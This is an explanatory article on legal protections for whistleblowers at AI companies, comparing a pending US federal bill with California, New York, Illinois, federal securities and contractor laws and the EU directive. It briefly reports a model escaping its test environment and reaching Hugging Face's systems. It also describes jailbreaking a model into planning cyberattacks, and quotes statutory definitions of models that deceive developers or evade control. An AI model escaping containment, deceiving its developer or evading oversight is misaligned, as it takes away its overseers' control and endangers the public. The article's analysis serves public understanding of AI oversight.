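# Whistleblower Protection for Employees of AI Companies

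## What retaliation law does and why AI employees asked for more

Whistleblower protection is the part of employment law that bars employers from punishing workers who report danger or lawbreaking, and lets workers seek redress if it happens. Such punishment, called retaliation, includes dismissal, demotion, threats, harassment and blacklisting, in which an employer discourages other firms from hiring the person. Whether a report counts as a protected disclosure, meaning one the law covers, depends on its content, whether the worker reasonably believed it, and who received it. A worker can lose on any one of these points even if nobody disputes that the company fired them for speaking up.

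In 2024, employees of the companies building the most advanced AI systems began publicly asking for more protection. Most American whistleblower statutes for private employees protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried these employees involved nothing illegal. The main federal response is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025.

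### At-will employment and its exceptions

Most private-sector workers in the United States work at will, which means either side may end the job at any time, without notice, and for any reason or none, unless a contract or a specific legal rule forbids it. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause, and only after a probationary period. So a company that fires an engineer for telling a regulator about a dangerous product has acted lawfully unless the engineer can show that an exception applies.

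Judges in most states have created an exception to at-will employment that lets workers sue over a firing that violates a clear public policy, such as being fired for refusing to commit a crime. The scope of the exception varies widely from state to state, and few people would risk their careers by relying on it.

The other exceptions come from statutes, which Congress has written one industry or subject at a time. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that there is no single federal whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, who may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety without identifying a broken law. Railroad workers have similar protection when they report hazardous safety or security conditions, and *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*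 (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) cites this as a precedent in favour of the AI bill. An engineer at an AI company who reports a comparable danger has no equivalent federal protection.

The gaps exist because Congress wrote these laws in response to crises. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Sayidali and colleagues argue that financial whistleblower law has always lagged behind for this reason, and they want Congress to legislate for AI before a catastrophe.

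### Forbidding retaliation, opening a channel, paying for information

A whistleblower law can do three things. It can forbid retaliation, which mostly helps after the harm, when a worker who has lost a job files a complaint to try to get the job and the pay back. It can open a reporting channel, by naming an office that must receive reports or by making companies run their own channel. Sarbanes-Oxley, for instance, requires the audit committees of listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting from employees. It can also create an award programme, which pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties their information helps to collect. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had awarded more than $2.2 billion this way by mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold.

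People stay silent for different reasons, so one measure cannot replace another. A right to sue does little for a researcher who knows of no one in government who could understand the report. Reinstatement may mean little to someone who expects never to be trusted in the industry again, but a large award might persuade that person to report.

The AI whistleblower bill mainly does the first of these jobs. It protects reports that workers make inside the company, to Congress, to the Attorney General and to regulatory or law enforcement agencies, but it pays no awards. Bullock and Arnold like that the bill requires little of companies, which have no forms to file or safety practices to adopt and comply by not retaliating against lawful whistleblowers. The drawback is that the bill does nothing to ensure that officials who receive reports about a model's behaviour can evaluate them.

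### What insiders know

The case for protecting AI employees in particular rests on their inside knowledge. Before a company releases a model, its staff test what the model can do, look for ways around its safeguards and decide whether the results are acceptable. They also learn of security lapses, such as a weakness that would let a foreign government steal the model. Outsiders usually see only the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, said in a statement that Chuck Grassley's office published in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do.

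Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose new model beats its competitors' models on many benchmarks. A routine internal test then shows that, with a bit of jailbreaking (prompting that gets a model past its safeguards), the model will plan and execute cyberattacks that the testers believe could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. When an employee confidentially gives the real results to a government agency, the company fires them.

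Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether the company broke the law by releasing the model, though a prosecutor might be able to successfully prosecute it after a disaster because some federal criminal laws are very broad. The employee's protection is therefore uncertain too. Many statutes cover a worker who reasonably but mistakenly believes that the employer broke a law, but only if there is some law the worker could plausibly have had in mind.

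Something close to this hypothetical has since happened. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Since Bullock and Arnold wrote, California has narrowed the gap with SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which protects some reports of danger. But Sayidali and colleagues note that it covers only potential catastrophes, which could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

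Governments can also learn about risky models by requiring tests before release, outside audits, registration, or accident reports. Bullock and Arnold observed in 2025 that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory. They expected insiders to remain a key source even if it did, since the SEC still relies on whistleblowers in a heavily regulated market. The analogy is reasonable but loose, because a securities whistleblower usually reports a breach of a known rule to an agency that has specialist staff and can collect penalties. Someone who reports a dangerous but lawful model may have no such agency to report to.

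Supporters of the bill also appeal to history. In 2025, twenty-two whistleblower, technology and labour groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee handling it. In the passage that Chuck Grassley's office quoted, they wrote that employees and industry insiders, rather than regulators, had "consistently been among the first to warn" about the technologies they build. They mentioned engineers who exposed AI models released without proper safeguards, and former staff who disclosed data on digital harms to young people. These examples, chosen by advocates, show that insiders sometimes warn first. That is enough to justify protecting them, but to support "consistently", the groups would also need to count the cases in which no insider spoke.

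### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. A few weeks earlier, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign sweeping non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned.

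Eleven of the signers had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signers asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement may bar criticism of the company over risk, and the company will not punish such criticism by interfering with equity or other vested benefits.
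2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

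The fourth request went furthest. The signers wrote that people should stay free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists. They accepted that employees should use such a process first once it exists, and that they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

The signers made their legal argument in one sentence of the letter: "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". They added that many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. Those risks ranged from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous systems that could end in human extinction. Their description of American law is broadly right for private employees, with exceptions such as the railroad rule. The law's focus on illegal activity is also why a promise to obey existing whistleblower law would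 not have satisfied them.

But they addressed the letter to companies, which can withdraw voluntary commitments. Bullock and Arnold make the same point about OpenAI's promise not to enforce its exit terms, which left other AI companies free to propose similar ones. The controversy helped persuade lawmakers that a statute was necessary, but their bill meets the letter's requests only in part. It would forbid retaliation over reports to the government or within the company, and stop companies from using contracts to make employees give up those rights. It does not require the anonymous process or protect employees who go to the press. Bullock and Arnold think it is sensible to leave out press disclosures, because too broad a law might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor.

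### A procedure borrowed from aviation

The bill's sponsors took its complaint procedure from AIR21, an aviation act of 2000 whose whistleblower section covers airline workers. Under that procedure, a worker complains to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation as well as workplace hazards. Either side can contest OSHA's findings and have a Labor Department administrative law judge hear the case afresh. The worker must show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, meaning it played some part. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

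Congress has reused this procedure repeatedly, either by citing the aviation statute or by writing similar steps into a new one.

| Year | Law | Whose reports | Link to the aviation procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | AIR21 | Airline workers and airline contractors' staff, on air safety | Sets up the procedure |
| 2002 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Employees of publicly traded companies, on shareholder fraud | Adopts it by reference |
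| 2007 | Amendments to the Federal Railroad Safety Act | Railroad workers, on safety and security | Adopt it by reference |
| 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | Employees of public companies' subsidiaries and affiliates | Extends Sarbanes-Oxley to them; also creates the SEC award programme |
| 2012 | Highway and transport act known as MAP-21 | Workers at vehicle makers, parts suppliers and dealerships, on vehicle safety | Writes out similar steps |
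| 2021 | Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 | Workers who report money laundering | Adopts it by reference |
| 2025 | AI whistleblower bill | Current and former AI workers, including independent contractors | Would adopt it by reference |

Unlike AIR21, Sarbanes-Oxley lets the worker take the case to a federal court if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. Later laws copied this provision too, with varying time limits.

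Borrowing the procedure of an existing law spares Congress from designing a tribunal and brings years of decisions on what the words mean. It does not settle who may use the procedure, which was a serious problem in the early years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recount in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Labor Department read the law narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. The figures come from a protest by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who had written the provision. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014, twelve years after the law passed, the Supreme Court held that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors.

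### Where the bill stands

Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Senate bill on 15 May 2025. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists two more Republicans and three Democrats as original cosponsors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, introduced a companion bill in the House. Bullock and Arnold thought at the time that the legislation was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, since industry had barely objected.

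The bill then stalled. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where he does not set the agenda. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an unofficial tracking page, still showed the May 2025 referral as the last action, and only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored the bill.

The sponsors have since tried to attach the protections to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass. Grassley and Coons filed a nearly identical version as an amendment on 24 June 2026. Congressional Record (2026) lists it among more than 200 amendments filed around the same time, each "ordered to lie on the table". In the Senate, that phrase means that a senator can call the amendment up, and it doesn't imply a vote for or against. Congress has used this route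 before, enacting protection for federal contractors' employees in the defence act for 2013 and the money-laundering law in the one for 2021. In July the House passed its own version of the new bill by 216 votes to 212, as *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported. The two chambers must agree on a single text, so even if the Senate adopts the amendment, it still has to survive the negotiations.

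Obernolte has meanwhile circulated a much wider proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June that has its own section against retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the stronger of the two. When they wrote, on 20 August 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and they saw the defence bill as the best chance of a vote. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

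## Which laws protect an AI employee today

While the federal bill is pending, an AI employee's protection depends mostly on where they work and who employs them. A lawyer would check whether each law in force covers the worker and the kind of report they made, and whether the report went to a recipient listed in that law.

A simpler version of Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example shows how far the answers differ. A researcher at a privately owned lab finds that its new model, once jailbroken, can cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company releases the model with safeguards its staff know are weak. In this version, the company lies to nobody, and no statute clearly forbids the release. The researcher reports the problem to a manager and then to a government agency, and the company fires the researcher for doing so.

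### California's general law

In 2025 Bullock and Arnold called California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. It covers employees in every industry. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, employees may report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The section applies even if reporting is part of the employee's job, which matters to safety researchers because they are often paid to write such reports.

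California employers may not retaliate against an employee because they expect that employee to report, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's guidance, *Whistleblower Protections*. Since 2024, the state has also presumed retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of the employee's report.

Section 1102.5 does not protect a researcher who reports that the company did something dangerous but legal, even if the report is correct. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the section leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to run safety evaluations and to attack models in search of weaknesses. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee.

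A fired employee may also be able to sue under the judge-made rule against firings that violate public policy, which Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, mentions as a possible fallback. But California courts require the policy to rest on a constitutional provision, a statute or a regulation, so the employee still has to find a law that the company broke.

### What SB 53 adds

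California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Three months earlier, an expert group convened by the governor had recommended whistleblower protections as one way to get more information out of a secretive industry, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025).

The law has applied since 1 January 2026 to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies have probably qualified since, but the law may not protect employees of smaller labs at all.

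Within those companies, the new protection for reports of danger applies only to "covered employees". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI legislation, defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes injury or property loss, and a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

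It is unclear how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of model weights counts as an incident, while a narrow one might include only the members of a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. A product engineer who happens to discover a danger is probably not covered under either reading. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy, who had backed an early draft, complained that legislators had "winnowed down" the protection to certain people and certain threats.

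Our researcher tests dangerous capabilities and so probably counts as a covered employee. The harder question is whether the report does. SB 53 protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

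- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Tens of millions of dollars is far short of a billion, though the researcher could argue that an attack on a power grid or a hospital network would injure more than 50 people. The requirement about human oversight is a bigger obstacle. The Institute for Law & AI reads it as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, whatever its scale, and a jailbroken model usually follows the instructions of the person who jailbroke it. The researcher's lawyer could reply that a criminal who types one instruction and leaves the model to work alone for two days is not meaningfully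 supervising it. The wording leaves room for that argument, but the researcher would learn whether a judge agreed only after being fired.

The definition excludes other serious harms too. Gantt gives the example of a model that fosters emotional attachment in its users and contributes to psychotic episodes. The Institute for Law & AI points to a model that might kill hundreds of people through separate events at different times, deaths that may not count as a "single incident".

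A better option is to report that the company broke its own commitments. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. It also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the framework said the company would not release a model with this level of hacking skill without strong safeguards, the release may have broken state law. Section 1102.5 then protects any employee who reports the breach, even one who is not a "covered employee" under SB 53. The researcher should therefore read the framework closely before reporting anything. How much it helps depends on how specific it is, and the company may change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

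Covered employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The law does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not cover members of Congress. The list also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their incident reports there. An employee can still report a breach of law to that office under section 1102.5.

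SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the person monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The "Right to Warn" letter called for an anonymous process that also reached outside the company. An employee who reports may still be easy to identify, because few people will know about any given problem and nothing in SB 53 expressly stops a company from trying to work out who reported it. Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who is sincere but careless could therefore use the channel properly, be identified and have no claim under SB 53.

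SB 53 gives the Attorney General more powers than duties. The office runs a whistleblower hotline and may share employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly summary of them. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but these apply to breaches of the transparency rules. For retaliation, the Institute for Law & AI puts the state's maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, although the worker can also sue for damages. The institute also finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to step in when a danger involves no violation of the law,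 as in the researcher's case.

### New York and Illinois

The researcher would be better protected in New York. Section 740 of that state's Labor Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects a worker who reasonably believes that an employer's activity breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law applies regardless of how many deaths the danger could cause or how much computing power the employer used. It covers current and former employees and individual independent contractors.

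Workers may report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes Congress, courts, regulators, prosecutors and police. Before going to a public body, they must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe the supervisor already knows and will not act. The researcher told a manager first, so this requirement should not be a problem. The company's best argument would be that the danger was not specific, since nobody had yet misused the model. Test results showing particular attacks on particular kinds of infrastructure would help rebut it.

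New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Earlier drafts contained whistleblower protections, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped them. The omission matters less because section 740 already protects more people and more kinds of report than SB 53 does. However, AI workers in New York don't get the anonymous internal channel that California requires.

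The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* may indirectly widen the protection under section 740. The New York State Senate's text of the act requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks. It also requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Violating any of these duties would be illegal, so section 740 should protect a worker who reports a violation.

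Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that legislators generally chose the more robust version where the California and New York laws differed, and that they adopted California's whistleblower section. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definitions of covered employees and catastrophic risk almost word for word, so it would not protect the researcher, for the same reasons. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027 and the framework duty on 1 January 2028. During 2027, Illinois employees will therefore have no state framework duty whose breach they could report.

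But Illinois also has a general Whistleblower Act, which protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. They may report the danger to a government agency, a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member. An AI worker in Chicago is better off relying on this older law than on the new one.

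The general statutes may also be less vulnerable to federal legal challenge. The law firm Davis Polk notes that President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 raised the prospect of federal lawsuits against state AI laws considered too onerous. SB 53 and its counterparts are obvious candidates for such lawsuits. Section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act apply across industries, so it would be hard to describe either as AI regulation.

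### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

The best-known federal whistleblower laws protect people who report fraud on investors. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it, and to subsidiaries included in their consolidated accounts. It covers American staff at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but generally not staff at a privately owned lab. It protects employees who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule or any federal law on shareholder fraud. They can report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else in the company with authority to investigate. A worker who suffers retaliation uses the complaint procedure in the federal aviation whistleblower law.

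It is unclear whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers a private lab as a contractor because it sells services to listed companies. The Supreme Court's 2014 decision on contractors, *Lawson v. FMR*, concerned private firms that managed mutual funds. The funds were public companies with no employees of their own, so only the contractors' staff could blow the whistle. The Court declined to decide how far the rule extended beyond such cases, and a lab that sells software to listed customers is in a very different position.

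The Dodd-Frank Act has its own ban on retaliation, which also covers companies that are not listed. An employee of a private AI lab can qualify because the securities laws forbid fraud in the sale of any shares, including in the private funding rounds AI labs use to raise money. But the employee must report to the SEC, since Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides it with information about a securities violation.

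The Supreme Court enforced that definition strictly in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company that owned data centres, reported suspected securities violations to senior management, and the company fired him. He had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank, although he had not told the SEC. An SEC rule extended Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation to people who reported only internally, but all nine justices ruled against him because the SEC could not change a definition that Congress had written.

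Under Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion, someone who has reported to the SEC can sue even if the employer didn't know about that report and retaliated over an internal one. Since 2020, SEC rules have required the report to the agency to be in writing and to come before the retaliation. A worker who wants Dodd-Frank's protection is therefore safer writing to the SEC before telling a manager, or at least at the same time, although companies usually prefer to hear first.

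In the example, the company deceived no investor, so neither law applies, whoever owns the lab.

### The federal contractor law

One federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects private employees who report a danger that breaks no law. Congress passed it as a four-year pilot in the defence act for 2013 and made it permanent in 2016. It covers employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients who report gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant, waste of federal money, abuse of authority, a breach of law related to the contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A parallel law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors. The parallel law matters for AI because the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

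The phrase about danger does not mention the federal contract, while the phrases around it do. Read literally, the law would bar a lab that sells a chatbot to one agency from retaliating against an employee who reports the dangers of a different model. The company would surely argue that a law about contractors covers only their work for the government, so the employee has a good argument but could still lose.

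Employees may also misjudge who can receive a protected disclosure. The statute's list includes members of Congress, inspectors general (the watchdogs inside federal agencies), the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement, courts, and the officials who oversee the contract. Inside the company, it includes only people responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct, which may leave out an ordinary line manager. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does not clearly qualify unless its staff manage the contract in question, even though it tests AI models and seems a natural place to send evidence about a dangerous one. The statute also excludes intelligence agencies and many disclosures by their contractors.

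### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people than any of these American laws. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, trainees, volunteers and shareholders who learn of a breach through their work. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, but workers may go straight to a public authority. In court, workers rely on the national law that their member state uses to put the directive into effect.

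The directive covers a narrower range of subjects, protecting reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, privacy and financial services. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the directive to breaches of that Act. Before then, the directive protected a worker who reported an AI problem only if the report fell within one of the older fields. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, but it did not propose changing the date for Article 87.

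In the EU, the researcher would largely avoid this difficulty, because the release may well have been unlawful. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The EU's code of practice for these companies names cyber offence as one such risk. Releasing a model with safeguards that staff know are weak looks like a failure to mitigate that risk. The researcher would not have to prove a breach, because the EU's whistleblower directive covers reasonable suspicions about potential breaches and protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true.

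In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the Act. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, encrypts them, and lets officials send follow-up questions through a secure inbox. People inside a lab can therefore report to specialists who supervise these models, an option most American whistleblowers can't count on.

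People outside the EU can also use the tool, but it gives them no obvious protection at home. Section 1102.5 concerns violations of American law, and New York's definition of a public body lists only American institutions. A researcher in San Francisco who reported a breach of the AI Act to the AI Office might have no claim against an employer that retaliated, even if the report helped the office a great deal.

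### The cyberattack case under each law

| Law | Is the researcher covered? | Does the report count? | Who may receive it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes, as an employee | Only with reasonable cause to believe a law or rule was broken | Government agency, manager, colleague who can investigate | Probably unprotected |
| California SB 53 | Probably, if the lab is a frontier developer | Probably not, unless the release broke the company's framework | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, covered colleague who can investigate | Probably unprotected |
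| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes; contractors too | Yes, as a substantial and specific danger | Supervisor, then usually a public body | Probably protected |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes, as an employee | Yes, with a good-faith belief in such a danger | Government agency, supervisor, officer, board member | Probably protected |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | No, the lab is private | No, nobody defrauded investors | Federal agency, Congress, supervisor, company investigator | Unprotected |
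| Dodd-Frank | Yes, if the researcher tells the SEC | No, for the same reason | SEC, in writing | Unprotected |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Only if the lab has a federal contract or grant | Probably, as a substantial and specific danger | Inspector general, Congress, contract official, law enforcement, company investigator | Depends on the contract |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes, if working in a member state | Probably, as a suspected breach of the AI Act | Company channel, national authority, AI Office | Probably protected |

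The same act by the same employee is probably protected in New York but probably not in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

### If the company misled investors

Suppose the lab was raising money at the time and falsely told investors that its model had passed every safety test. The researcher now has a violation of federal law to report, even though the danger is no greater than before. In California, section 1102.5 protects the report whether it goes to a manager or to an agency. SB 53 may also apply, since its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to public statements.

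Dodd-Frank protects a researcher at a private AI lab only if the researcher reports securities fraud to the SEC in writing before the company retaliates. Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply because the lab is private. An employee there who tells only a manager about the fraud and is fired the next day has no claim under either federal law. At a listed company, Sarbanes-Oxley would cover that report to the manager.

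The report also has to be about the deception. If a researcher writes only that the model is dangerous, the memo may not count as a report of fraud, even if the company committed the fraud by hiding that danger. A careful lawyer would have the researcher compare what the company told investors with the test results.

### If the report went to a journalist

If the researcher had instead given the test results only to a newspaper, no American law in the table would protect the researcher, because none lists the press as a recipient. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reached this conclusion about Sarbanes-Oxley in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011). Boeing had fired two auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The court held that the statute protects only reports to the recipients it names, and that a report to the press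 is not protected even if the story might later prompt an official to act.

The EU directive protects workers who go public in two situations. The first is when they have reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. The second is when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or have little chance of success. In that case they may go public immediately. A model that is already on sale and can cripple infrastructure might count as an imminent danger, but if a court disagreed, a worker who had gone to a newspaper before the AI Office would have lost protection.

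## Writing the rule: who is protected, for reporting what, and to whom

The AI whistleblower bill would add a federal rule on top of these laws. It would protect a worker only if they are a "covered individual" and report something the bill lists to a recipient the bill lists. Much of the bill's wording comes from Sarbanes-Oxley, and lawyers will argue over the places where it differs.

### Employees and contractors, at any company

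The bill before the U.S. Congress covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Former workers need protection because a company can still blacklist them after they leave. Covering contractors would protect the freelance testers whom California's section 1102.5 leaves out.

The bill does not define an AI company. It defines an "employer" as any person or business in commerce that pays someone for work and, unlike SB 53, sets no threshold for computing power or revenue. Such a threshold would exclude small labs with dangerous models. Without one, the bill would protect a bank clerk who reports that the bank's loan software illegally discriminates, as well as a researcher at OpenAI. One objection is that, as AI spreads into every office, this becomes a general whistleblower law that Congress never debated as one. But few people think an employer should be free to punish a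 clerk for reporting illegal conduct.

The bill's term "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation. A company that built its newest model into an office suite might therefore argue that reports about the model are not protected. That argument should fail for most reports, because the bill's definition of artificial intelligence separately includes machine-learning techniques. It is stronger against reports of security lapses, which depend on the narrower term "artificial system".

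### Outside evaluators

AI companies often let independent organisations test their models before release. In their July 2026 proposals for amending the bill, Gitau and colleagues argue that it does not cover these testers. They wrote the proposals for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. An evaluator might discover that a lab reported only its favourable results, or misled a regulator about them. But the evaluator works for the testing organisation, not the lab, and the partnership between the two may be unpaid.

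The bill would still stop the testing organisation from firing an evaluator who told Congress about the lab. It may not stop retaliation by the lab, which could cut off the evaluator's access, ask for a different evaluator, or drop the organisation. The bill also protects internal reports only when they go to people who work for the reporter's own employer. An evaluator who emails the lab's head of safety has therefore not made a protected disclosure, even if the testing organisation retaliates.

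Gitau and colleagues rely on *Lawson v. FMR*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision about employees of contractors. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that ran Fidelity's mutual funds. Lawson complained that her employer overstated its expenses, and Zang complained that a draft SEC filing was inaccurate. Both said their employers then retaliated. The firms argued that Sarbanes-Oxley protects only a public company's own employees.

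The Court ruled six to three for Lawson and Zang. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids a public company's contractors from retaliating against "an employee", and Justice Ginsburg's opinion held that in ordinary English the phrase includes the contractor's own employees. She also pointed to Enron, whose outside accountants and lawyers had been well placed to notice the fraud. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that a babysitter could now bring a federal case against a parent who worked for a public company.

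*Lawson* helps evaluators less than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because both plaintiffs were suing their own employers. Ginsburg observed that a contractor can rarely punish the staff of the public company it serves. Evaluators need a rule for the reverse situation, in which the customer punishes someone who works for its supplier. They could argue that the bill already covers this, since it bars any "employer" from "directly or indirectly" blacklisting a covered individual, and the lab is an employer even though it doesn't employ the evaluator. A court that read the bill as literally as Ginsburg read Sarbanes-Oxley might accept this argument. But workers waited twelve years for the *Lawson* ruling, and Congress could settle this question now without waiting for a court.

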